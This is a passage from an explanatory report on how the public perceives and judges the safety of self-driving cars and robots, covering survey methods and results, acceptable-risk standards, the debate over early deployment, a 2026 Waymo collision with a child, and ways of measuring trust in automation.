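The study supports a modest conclusion. Inie deliberately did not count how many people used each kind of reasoning, so the size of the difference is unknown. The descriptions also contained no failure rates, so participants could say little about likelihood. Some preferred the bus because they assumed it had a driver.

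Attention to severity is not necessarily a mistake. Inie asks whether people would trust a system that fails 20% of the time with minor consequences more than one that fails 0.01% of the time but could injure someone. If expected harm is the standard, the answer depends on how much worse the injury is:

20% ÷ 0.01% = 2,000

Most people would consider a death more than 2,000 times as bad as a poor restaurant recommendation, and they would be right to prefer a system that frequently makes poor recommendations to one whose rare failures are fatal. Ignoring likelihood entirely would still be a mistake, since a rare enough catastrophe does less expected harm than a common nuisance.

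### Methods of measurement

Rating scales, such as "very safe" to "very unsafe", are inexpensive to use and easy to answer, and they let researchers compare many hazards. But the points on the scale have no fixed meaning. One person may call a car "somewhat unsafe" because of a 1-in-1,000 chance of injury, and another because of a 1-in-a-million chance. Researchers therefore cannot subtract a rating from a crash rate to measure the gap between perceived and actual risk.

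A stated probability can be compared with the actual risk, but people are bad at expressing tiny chances. At the US average of about one death per 80 million miles, a five-mile trip carries roughly a 1-in-16-million chance that someone dies. A respondent who puts the chance at 1% is 160,000 times too high, and probably means only "unlikely". Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about two hazards and comparing the answers. Answers of 1% for both an automated vehicle and a human driver, for example, show that the respondent considers them equally dangerous.

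Willingness to ride or pay brings a question closer to a real decision, though it also captures price, convenience and taste. In a poll of 1,000 British adults, YouGov found that 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one at the same price and convenience. Suppose a passenger would pay $2 extra for the human driver on a five-mile trip, and values avoiding one death at $10 million. If safety were the only motive, the payment would imply an extra risk of death of:

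$2 ÷ $10,000,000 = 1 in 5 million

This is about three times the entire average risk of the trip. The passenger may believe that, but is more likely paying partly for help with luggage or to keep a driver employed.

Simulators let researchers observe behaviour directly. In a virtual street, they can measure how large a gap a pedestrian needs before stepping out in front of a driverless car, and compare it with the gap for a car with a driver. Participants may be bolder than they would be on a real street, because they know the virtual car can't hurt them. Behaviour can also reflect how people expect others to act. In a survey by TBD National Center, about one in five Americans said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, perhaps because they expect it always to stop. Only 22% felt comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car.

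Bodily measures, such as heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating), can show when someone reacts to an event, such as a car braking late. They do not depend on how well people describe their feelings. But the body reacts in similar ways to fear, excitement and physical effort, so a raised heart rate on a first robotaxi ride could come from enjoyment. Researchers usually need a self-report as well to interpret these measures.

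### What recent surveys found

Most polls measure comfort, fear or willingness, and their results depend on the wording. AAA, the American motoring organisation, asks drivers whether they are afraid of self-driving cars. FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that 61% were afraid in AAA's January 2025 poll, down from 66% the year before. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* adds that the share who would trust a self-driving car to carry them rose from 9% to 13%. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) asked how likely people were to try "a self-driving taxi service such as Waymo". A poll by Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, covered in hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, asked about willingness to use robotaxis.

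| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Subject of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| TBD National Center | February–March 2026 | 8,567 US adults | Comfort riding alone in an autonomous vehicle | 24.7% somewhat or very comfortable |
| hi-tech.ua | March 2026 | 2,081 people in the US | Willingness to use robotaxis | 53% not willing |
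| YouGov | 1–5 May 2026 | 1,112 US adult citizens | Wanting to ride, given the opportunity | 55% probably or definitely would not |
| Marist Poll | 17–21 July 2025 | 1,542 US adults | Likelihood of trying a self-driving taxi | 56% not very likely or not likely at all |
| FI Showroom | January 2025 | Over 1,000 US drivers | Fear of riding in a self-driving vehicle | 61% afraid |
| Bautista and colleagues | Late 2022 to early 2026 | About 42,000 adults in 29 countries | Comfort in a driverless car, from 0 to 10 | 57% answered 0 to 3 |

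The American surveys found similar shares of people at ease. In Pew's results, 23% would be at least somewhat comfortable riding, close to TBD National Center's 24.7%. The negative answers vary much more, from 53% to 71%. Marist's lower figure may reflect the familiar brand name, or it may be lower because someone can be nervous about a ride and still want to try it. The surveys also took place at different times, so only an experiment that randomly assigned the wording within one sample could separate these explanations.

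A middle option also reduces the number of negative answers. Bautista and colleagues counted answers of 4 to 6 as neither comfortable nor uncomfortable, whereas Pew offered no neutral point between "somewhat" and "not too" comfortable. In an older poll across 17 countries and territories, YouGov asked whether the idea of self-driving vehicles made people nervous, and 27% neither agreed nor disagreed. Without that option, some of them would presumably have said they were nervous.

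Even basic terms such as "driverless car" confuse some people. Pew Research Center (2026) defined a driverless car in its question as "a car that drives itself without a driver". Without such a definition, many respondents may think of a car that only helps its driver steer and brake. Moran (2026), in *I have been in a driverless car… probably!*, reports that 11.5% of 1,000 UK residents said in March that they had ridden in a self-driving vehicle, but follow-up questions showed that only 6% had. Butler Eagle's *Americans still don't trust self-driving cars, poll shows* describes an older poll in which a fifth of respondents wrongly believed they could already own a completely driverless car.

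Differences between countries get more attention than they deserve. The British were the most wary in YouGov's eight-country study, published in November 2026, but Bautista and colleagues found that only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes across their three questions was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

It is also unclear whether opinion is changing. In the eight-country study, 73% of Britons were uneasy, the same share who told YouGov in April 2021 that they would be uncomfortable as a passenger, though the surveys were separate. In the United States, Broderick (2026) reported in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Scripps News, October) that people may be warming to self-driving cars. Zhang and colleagues found that comfort with robotaxis fell up to 2025, so any warming would be recent.

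### Whether the surveys show error

People can feel uneasy without estimating the risk, so a survey can show that they are mistaken only if it asks questions whose answers can be checked against crash data.

The USC survey comes closer to measuring perceived risk because it asked about safety from crashes. Autonomous vehicles had the lowest share of "safe" ratings of any form of transport, so residents seem to consider them less safe than human-driven cars, although IIHS found that Waymo's cars in Los Angeles had 71% fewer police-reportable crashes. But the share could also be low because people didn't know how safe the vehicles were, as only 5% had used such a service in the past year. The survey report also notes that residents might distrust Waymo's technology or worry about how other drivers would react to it.

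YouGov asked Americans whether a car driven by an average person or a driverless car is currently safer to ride in. Of the respondents, 65% chose the average person, 7% chose the driverless car, 12% saw no difference and 15% were unsure. When asked to compare a driverless car with a car they drove themselves, 72% chose their own driving and 8% chose the driverless car. A careful, sober driver may well be safer than average, but would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo's published figure. If respondents had Waymo's cars in mind, most of them were wrong about which is safer.

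Other answers in the same poll suggest that this belief is less settled. Only 34% thought that widespread use of driverless cars would increase the number of people killed or injured, while 21% expected a decrease. At least 31% (65 − 34) therefore considered human drivers safer today without expecting driverless cars to cause more casualties. Some of them probably expect the technology to improve, and others may have answered the first question by choosing the ride they would prefer.

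Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report found that 32% of respondents would prefer a human driver even if robotaxis were safe and cheaper, and that one in three would not ride in a robotaxi for any amount of money. Hypothetical answers are unreliable, and respondents may not have believed the premise. Taken at face value, though, these answers mean that correcting mistaken beliefs about crashes would still leave about a third of respondents as potential opponents of robotaxis.

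A 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues shows how researchers could ask people to estimate a crash rate, which none of these surveys did. Participants were told how many Americans died each year from one cause, such as motor accidents, and estimated the deaths from 40 others. Compared with official statistics, they overestimated rare and dramatic causes such as tornadoes and botulism, and underestimated common ones such as stroke and diabetes. Participants told that motor accidents caused 50,000 deaths a year gave higher estimates than those told that electrocution caused 1,000, but both groups ranked the causes in much the same order.

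Researchers could ask a similar question about robotaxis by telling respondents that average human drivers would have 377 injury crashes in 100 million miles on the streets where Waymo operates, then asking how many Waymo's cars have over the same distance. Waymo's own figure is 67. Someone who answered 200 would correctly rank Waymo's cars as safer but overestimate the danger threefold, while an answer of 500 would get the ranking wrong.

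The survey question would have to name the company. If a respondent imagines a Tesla robotaxi when asked about "a driverless car", nobody outside Tesla can check their belief about its crash rate without published mileage.

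## How safe people say a machine must be

Acceptable risk is the level of risk that a person or authority is willing to allow. Unlike perceived risk, which crash data can show to be wrong, it is a decision, and it depends on the benefits, who receives them and what the alternatives are, as well as on the size of the risk. Two people who both estimate Waymo's injury-crash rate correctly can still disagree about whether to ride in its cars or allow them on the street.

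Whether to ride in a driverless car and whether to permit it on the road are also separate decisions. A person can refuse to ride in one and still be content for neighbours to use one. A regulator has to decide for everyone the car passes, including people who will never ride in it.

### Voluntary and imposed risks

One way to find an acceptable level of risk is to look at the risks people already live with. The American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits in a 1969 paper in *Science*. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. A robotaxi creates both kinds of risk, because it can injure pedestrians as well as the passengers who chose to ride in it.

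Starr's method assumes that society has already struck a good balance between risk and benefit. Critics replied that people may put up with a danger because they don't know about it or have no alternative. When Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly in 1978, the respondents rated many existing risks as too high. Other researchers found that Starr's results depended heavily on how he had handled the data. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested that people may object to imposed risks largely because many of them are potentially catastrophic or unfairly shared.

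Starr's factor of 1,000 doesn't describe ordinary traffic. Pedestrians don't choose the risk from passing cars, yet an hour of walking beside a road is nowhere near 1,000 times safer than an hour of driving on it. Whether a risk is chosen or imposed still matters morally, but the factor is a poor basis for a safety standard.

### How many times safer

The alternative is to ask people what risk they would accept. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China. They randomly assigned each participant to judge either human-driven or self-driving traffic, so nobody was asked to compare the two. Participants rated a series of death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people a year to 1 in 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

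The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers, showing how the share of people who accept a risk falls as the risk rises. They then read the curves in reverse. If half of one group accepts 4 deaths per million people and half of the other accepts only 1, the second group is asking for traffic that is four times as safe. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and compared the two countries. Averaged over several levels of acceptance, participants wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human-driven ones by these factors:

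| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The researchers summarise the demand as four to five times as safe, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the Chinese study treated this as a "tolerable" level and a hundredfold improvement as "broadly acceptable". Waymo's published injury record already meets the lower standard, because 82% fewer injury crashes makes its cars more than five times as safe by that measure. Its record is still too short to show whether it also meets that standard for deaths.

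These participants also found the current risk of human driving unacceptable. Half of the South Koreans would accept no more than about 1 death per 100,000 people a year from human-driven cars, when the actual rate was 8.5. In China the actual rate was about 90 times the level that half of participants would accept. People in both countries travel by road every day, so they must tolerate more risk in practice than they call acceptable in a survey. The ratio between the two groups is more informative than the absolute levels, because whatever made participants strict about one type of car probably affected the other too.

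Liu and colleagues tested the ratio by describing a self-driving taxi to 120 South Korean participants as five times as safe as the average driver. The participants rated its risk as acceptable as that of an average human taxi driver (4.61 and 4.62 out of 10), though they still feared it more. Another group, told that the taxi was only as safe as the average driver, rated it 4.01, against 4.57 for the human. This supports the idea that people want a machine to be safer than a human driver, but the study did not test a taxi two or three times as safe, which people might have found just as acceptable.

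### Drivers who think they are better than average

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about an Uber or Lyft driver with a known safety record. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

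Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and people who rated their own driving more highly wanted the machine to be safer. This is reasonable if their self-ratings are accurate, because a very safe driver gains no safety from a car that drives only slightly better than the average person.

Some people who consider themselves safer than the average driver could be right. If ten people each drive a million miles, and nine have one crash while the tenth has 11, the average is two crashes. Nine of the ten are then better than average, and half of all crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. Shariff and colleagues avoided this problem in a second survey, of 896 people, by asking what percentage of American drivers the participants were safer than. The median answer was 76%. Half of all drivers cannot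 be in the safest quarter, so many participants must have overrated themselves.

The third study tested whether this mistake causes the high demands. Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. Those participants placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for everyone else, and they demanded less safety from human drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not detectably change. Across the whole sample, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Overrating one's own driving is associated with stricter demands on machines, but reducing it doesn't seem to relax them.

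The third study took place in May 2018, two months after the Uber death, when hardly anyone could have ridden in a driverless car. All three studies also asked about imaginary cars.

### More recent evidence from Britain

In a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people in the UK, described by Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, willingness to use an automated vehicle rose steeply with its safety. The comparison was with a "competent and careful" human driver:

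| Safety of the vehicle | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

Like the older studies, this one found that equal safety satisfies only a minority of people. It also found that about a quarter were unwilling even at the highest level of safety. It does not exactly replicate the earlier work, because a careful driver is a higher standard than an average one and "much safer" has no number attached.

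The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) explored the reasons for people's views in six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most participants considered the average driver too low a standard. They accepted "careful and competent", the benchmark in British law, once the organisers had explained that it was higher than average. Some rural non-drivers thought machines should not be compared with humans at all. An urban non-driver disagreed, arguing that people forgive human drivers some accidents and should give automated cars the same chance.

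The participants were not a representative sample, but the workshops separated drivers from non-drivers, which few surveys do. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, while none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) observes that researchers usually ask how risky machines seem and seldom ask the same about human drivers. People who demand that a machine be "safer than a human" can mean quite different levels of safety, depending on which humans they have in mind.

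### The argument for deploying early

If people demand a machine several times as safe as a human, meeting that demand may take years, and human drivers will go on killing people in the meantime. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled the effect of allowing automated vehicles onto the roads when they are 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In their model, early deployment saved hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years.

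The argument runs as follows:

1. If a machine doesn't drive a given mile, an average human driver will.
2. A machine that is safer than the average driver therefore prevents some deaths with every mile it takes over.
3. Machines improve with experience on real roads, so early deployment also produces very safe machines sooner.
4. Enough people will use the machines for these gains to matter.
5. A death prevented counts the same whoever would have died and whatever would have killed them.
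6. Regulators should therefore allow machines as soon as they are safer than the average driver.

Most of the safety benefit of self-driving machines can come from what they learn through experience. If machines took over a fifth of all driving in a hypothetical country with 40,000 road deaths a year and stayed 10% safer than humans, they would save 800 lives a year, or 8,000 in a decade. If experience steadily raised that advantage from 10% to 90% over the decade, it would average 50% and they would save 40,000 lives. Four-fifths of that total depends on the assumption that machines need public roads to improve, but they might learn some of the same lessons through simulation or supervised driving.

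In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) contrasts the news coverage of Waymos stuck in San Francisco's December 2025 power cut with the roughly 115 Americans who die on the roads on an average day. He argues that the demand for flawless machines leads to deaths by slowing their adoption, and blames it partly on drivers' inflated view of themselves. His case relies on Waymo's 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes at the time, and on that record holding as the fleet grows and moves to new places. With a reduction that large, he doesn't have to claim that a car barely better than average should be on the road. He accepts that his case can't yet extend to companies that don't publish their mileage.

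### Objections to deploying early

**The average includes drunk drivers.** The ten drivers described above average two crashes per million miles, so a machine that is 10% safer has 1.8. That is much worse than the nine good drivers, who have one each. Crashes fall from 20 to 18 if all ten drivers switch to the machine, but rise to about 27 if only the nine good drivers switch.

Defenders of early deployment can reply that robotaxis might appeal especially to people who have been drinking, which would make the result better than expected from the average. That depends on who switches to robotaxis, which can't be determined from a crash rate. The objection to early deployment is much weaker against a machine that is 82% safer than average, because in this example it would have 0.36 crashes per million miles, fewer than even the good drivers.

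The risk also falls on people who did not choose it. A robotaxi passenger accepts some risk in return for a ride, but a child on the pavement gets no direct benefit. One reply is that the child didn't consent to human drivers either, and is better off if the machines hit fewer pedestrians. Slotkin cites a 93% reduction in pedestrian injuries for Waymo.

That reply works for pedestrians as a group, but a smaller group, such as road workers, could still become worse off. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter essay that favours automated driving, points out that the argument from lives saved would justify any system that beats the average, however it behaved around children. A regulator could meet this objection by requiring a fleet to be no more dangerous than human drivers to any group the regulator can identify in advance. This requirement would cause some delay, and therefore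 some deaths among everyone else.

**Early harm may reduce later acceptance.** Liu and colleagues warn that people overreact to crashes involving self-driving cars, so deploying mediocre ones could put the public off better ones. Kalra and Groves, by contrast, assumed that people would use the machines. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to reduce public confidence and end the programmes responsible. Slotkin gives an older example of public rejection, a 1974 American rule requiring a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seatbelts. The device worked, but drivers hated it so much that Congress outlawed it within a year.

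In the invented country, machines that are 90% safer would save 7,200 lives a year. Early deployment of machines that stay 10% safer would save 8,000 lives over a decade, but if it caused a backlash that delayed the 90% safer machines by 14 months, the gain would be lost. If the early machines improved throughout the decade and saved 40,000 lives, the delay would have to exceed five and a half years to cancel the gain.

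Shariff and colleagues reply that norms can change quickly and that passengers often relax once they are in the car. Liu and colleagues admit that a strict standard could keep machines from gaining the experience they need to meet it. Neither side has measured how much a bad crash delays adoption across an industry. Waymo kept expanding after Cruise's failure, which suggests the damage can be largely limited to one company.

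### Mistakes and values

People may demand extreme safety from machines because they misjudge human drivers, in which case information could change the demand. Many people overrate their own driving, and many underestimate the harm that human drivers do. In the British survey, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. Someone who believes the average guess and wants machines to halve the toll has a target of about 5,700 casualties, which is 81% below the official figure.

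Another possible reason is that people don't believe what they are told about a machine's safety. Liu and colleagues told participants that a self-driving car was exactly as safe as an average driver, but participants still trusted its driving less, perhaps because they didn't believe the description. This lower trust statistically accounted for their lower acceptance of the risk, whereas fear did not. Participants in the British workshops openly distrusted information from manufacturers and most trusted independent certification and real-world results. It is reasonable to doubt a company's figures about its own product, and independent checks address that doubt better than repeating the figures does.

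People would still make other demands even if they had perfect information. Someone may hold that strangers should not face a new risk without a say in it, or that those who profit from robotaxis should not leave the danger to pedestrians. Slotkin concedes the same about jobs, writing that safety data can't address the fear of losing them because that fear "isn't a misperception".

The wish for control can come from a prediction or a preference. A passenger who wants a steering wheel to prevent crashes is predicting that taking over would make the ride safer, which is probably wrong if the machine is much safer than the passenger. Another passenger may prefer to face a slightly higher risk rather than hand over the decision.

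People's preferences about safety can also increase their risk. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants chose the first, accepting almost twice the chance of a bad outcome to avoid being injured by something meant to protect them. If they understood the numbers, their choice reflected a value, although few people would want a health service to apply it to everybody. If people felt the same way about self-driving cars sold as lifesavers, they would be stricter with them than with human drivers, however good the crash data were.

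### The school crash in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo had dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into a side street, where it was travelling at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

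Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Energy rises with the square of speed, so that impact would have carried more than five times as much energy. This comparison is stricter than one with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone.

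The model starts when the child comes into view. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) objects that a careful driver would already have slowed down. Other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars were nearby, and a child stepping out between vehicles is ordinary at school drop-off. Koopman also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

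A rough calculation shows that Waymo and Koopman could both be right. Suppose the human driver in Waymo's comparison takes one second to react and then brakes hard, slowing by about 15 mph each second. At 17 mph, that driver would travel 25 feet before braking and another 4 feet while slowing to 14 mph, so the girl must have appeared about 29 feet ahead. At 10 mph, the same driver would travel 15 feet before braking and 5 more before stopping, 9 feet short of her. A Waymo at 10 mph would have stopped too, so although its fast reactions made the collision less severe, a lower speed would probably have prevented it.

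Changing Lanes considers the risk of judging crashes in hindsight. If every crash is taken as proof that the machine should have been more careful, no machine can ever pass, and companies may avoid busy places altogether. The essay argues that the warning signs in this case were obvious beforehand. It proposes fixed rules for places such as school zones during operating hours, with a promise from regulators that a bad outcome elsewhere does not automatically imply fault. However, a rule limited to the school zone itself would not have covered the Santa Monica collision, which happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone, where the limit was 25 mph.

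NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 28 January into whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school had exercised "appropriate caution" (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The investigation covers how the cars behave in school zones and neighbouring streets, whether they obey speed limits, and how the car responded after the impact. The NTSB is investigating separately and intends to issue safety recommendations. In September 2026, its account still listed every aspect of the crash as under investigation.

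Investigators have video from the school and the car, which may show how fast the Waymo was going before it left the 15-mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash, but the NTSB has not found this. If it was speeding, it broke a rule that applies to every driver. Otherwise, investigators will have to judge how slowly a careful person would have driven there. Measuring how fast people drive on the same street at drop-off time would give them a firmer basis for that judgment than either Waymo's model or Koopman's expectation.

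## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Even a machine that meets a strict safety standard can cause harm if people rely on it in situations it can't handle. If they switch it off when it would have done better than they do, they lose the benefit it was built to provide. Most research on this problem began with autopilots and factory controllers, and much of it builds on Lee and See's review, *Trust in automation*, which distinguishes several ideas that everyday speech merges.

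Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that a machine will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, namely how far it deserves that trust. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the machine's action, checking it or overriding it. Greenberg and Marble define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to action than an attitude is. For Lee and See, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow.

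### How the three come apart

The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned and was therefore untrustworthy. They relied on it for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and finally ran aground. Lee and See contrast this with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the automation's potential benefit. Those controllers may have been trustworthy even though the operators did not trust them.

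How much operators rely on a machine can also differ from how much they trust it. A remote supervisor of 40 delivery robots may doubt their judgement but still approve every crossing because there is no time to look at each one. Another supervisor may trust a robot's automatic parking but park it by hand because that is quicker than switching the function on. Reliance also depends on operators' confidence in themselves. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe a measure in which operators rate how much they trust the machine and how much they trust themselves at the same task. The prediction is that they will hand the task over if they rate the machine higher. A highly skilled operator can therefore trust a machine a good deal but rarely use it, because they trust themselves more.

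Trust also differs from perceived risk. Perceived risk concerns how much harm might occur, while trust concerns whether to depend on the machine for something. A soldier may consider a roadside bomb extremely dangerous and still trust a robot to defuse it, and a customer may think a delivery robot harmless but not trust it to bring dinner before it gets cold. Bystanders may never face the question of trust, since a pedestrian can judge the danger from a passing robotaxi but has no say in whether to depend on its brakes.

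### "Trust" as a number inside a robot

Some engineers use the word for a quantity that the machine calculates about itself. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, proposes a way for humanoid robots in factories to notice that an accident is developing. The robot watches for precursors, which are small warning signs such as a slipping foot or a sudden twist of the torso. It estimates the probability of an accident, P, and defines its trust, T, as the remainder:

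P = (1 − e^(−cq)) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

T = 1 − P

Here m is the number of different kinds of precursor and q is how often they occur within a short period. The constants a, b and c set how sharply the estimate rises. With invented values of a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1, one precursor gives P = 0.08 and T = 0.92. Three different precursors, each occurring once, give P = 0.84 and T = 0.16. As T falls, the robot moves more cautiously or a safety override takes control.

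This could be useful because a robot that starts to fall has little time to react. Wen found that about 73% of the accidents in a collection of 126 events involved at least two precursors within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. But the demonstration simulated only one accident, in which a robot fell onto a person. Every event in the collection also belongs to one of twelve accident types, so the data can't show how often a robot slips slightly and recovers. P is therefore a warning score and can't be read as a measured accident rate.

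Wen states that T is an internal variable and not a human attitude, but the word "trust" could still mislead readers. T is the robot's estimate of one part of its own trustworthiness, and a worker standing beside it may know nothing about that estimate. If T drops to 0.16 while the worker is facing away, the worker's trust does not change. A company could then report better "trust calibration" because the robot's caution tracked its own estimate of danger more closely, without having asked or observed anyone.

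The formula also shows why the estimate may not be trustworthy. If a blocked camera or faulty sensor stops the robot from detecting any precursors, then q = 0, P = 0 and T = 1, so the robot's "trust" is complete even though it has no information. A switched-off robot could also score very well on safety because it is unlikely to hit anyone, but nobody would trust it to carry a box. Lee and See's definition covers that case because it concerns whether the machine will help a person reach a goal.

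### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), which was written for the US Air Force. It has 12 statements, each rated from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Its designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12.

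That step can hide a lot. Suppose one operator admires a robot's skill but suspects that its maker conceals faults, and rates every statement 6. Another has barely formed an opinion and rates every statement 2:

(7 × 6 + 5 × 2) ÷ 12 = 4.3

(7 × 2 + 5 × 6) ÷ 12 = 3.7

The two differ by four points on every statement, but by only about two-thirds of a point on the combined score.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether a single score for trust and distrust is justified. They showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, in scenarios involving an automated vehicle or a chatbot. A model with one underlying attitude fitted the answers poorly, while a model that separated trust from distrust fitted acceptably. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also found two factors, but evaluated the scale favourably. In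 its first two studies, with 270 Americans each, people who read about a self-driving car that performed well or acted with integrity gave it much higher scores than people who read about a worse one. These findings are compatible because a combined score can distinguish good machines from bad ones even though it may not clearly distinguish wary people from indifferent ones.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the scale also skews answers towards the positive end, and counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. A mean of 5 may therefore partly reflect this skew. Comparisons between two machines are less affected if the skew is similar for both. An expert review in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) adds that the designers tested single words but built the final scale from full statements,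 without reporting how they turned the words into statements.

Twelve questions are also too many to answer while supervising robots. Researchers often ask a single question instead, such as "How much do you trust the system?", and repeat it during the task. In another method, participants press a button to show that their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. This captures a drop in trust after a failure, which a questionnaire at the end might miss. However, each interruption can disturb the task, and studies are hard to compare because many researchers write their own question.

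### Two operators with the same trust

Kohn and colleagues warn that self-reported trust doesn't consistently match behaviour. Researchers can measure reliance by recording what people do when the machine is right and when it is wrong. Suppose two remote supervisors each rate their trust in a delivery robot at 5 out of 7. The robot proposes crossing a road 100 times. Ninety of these proposals are safe, but in the other ten the robot has missed an approaching car. The researchers record whether each supervisor accepts or refuses each proposal.

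| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe proposals accepted | 88 of 90 | 63 of 90 |
| Unsafe proposals accepted | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Under-reliance (safe proposals refused) | 2 ÷ 90 = 2% | 27 ÷ 90 = 30% |
| Over-reliance (unsafe proposals accepted) | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% |
| Correct decisions | 90 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

Two people, A and B, may have the same attitude to their robots, but if A looks after 20 and B only three, B has time to check them. From the trust ratings alone, we would have expected A and B to behave alike.

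The number of correct decisions is misleading too. A gets 90 right, but so would someone who accepted every proposal without looking. Whether A or B does better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting an unsafe crossing is k times as bad as a needless delay, A's mistakes are as bad as 8k + 2 needless delays, and B's are as bad as k + 27. The totals are equal when k is about 3.6. Since an unsafe crossing could cause a serious collision, nearly everyone would put k far higher and prefer B.

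Over-reliance is hard to measure with precision because good machines seldom fail. The rates of 8 in 10 for A and 1 in 10 for B are far apart, but their 95% intervals, about 44% to 97% and 0.3% to 45%, still leave some doubt. If the robot were wrong once in 1,000 proposals, a supervisor would have to judge about 10,000 to see ten failures. Experimenters can plant failures to save time, but participants then work with a less reliable machine than most real operators do, and may become more watchful.

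### What good calibration requires

Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Trust ratings, like ratings of perceived risk, are not in the same unit as the machine's record. To measure calibration, a researcher therefore has to ask operators for an estimate that is, such as the percentage of the machine's proposals they expect to be safe.

A supervisor's trust can match a robot's average reliability and still be wrong in particular conditions. Suppose the robot is right 95% of the time in dry weather and 65% in heavy rain, and one crossing in six takes place in heavy rain. Its overall rate is 90%, so a supervisor who always expects 90% will be too cautious in dry weather and much too relaxed in the rain. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They also want trust to be specific to each function,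 because a robot can be excellent at avoiding kerbs and poor at recognising cyclists. In work on automated vehicles, Walker et al. (2023) point out that trust depends on subjective factors as well as reliability, and that these factors don't always match the machine's record.

### Evidence of overtrust

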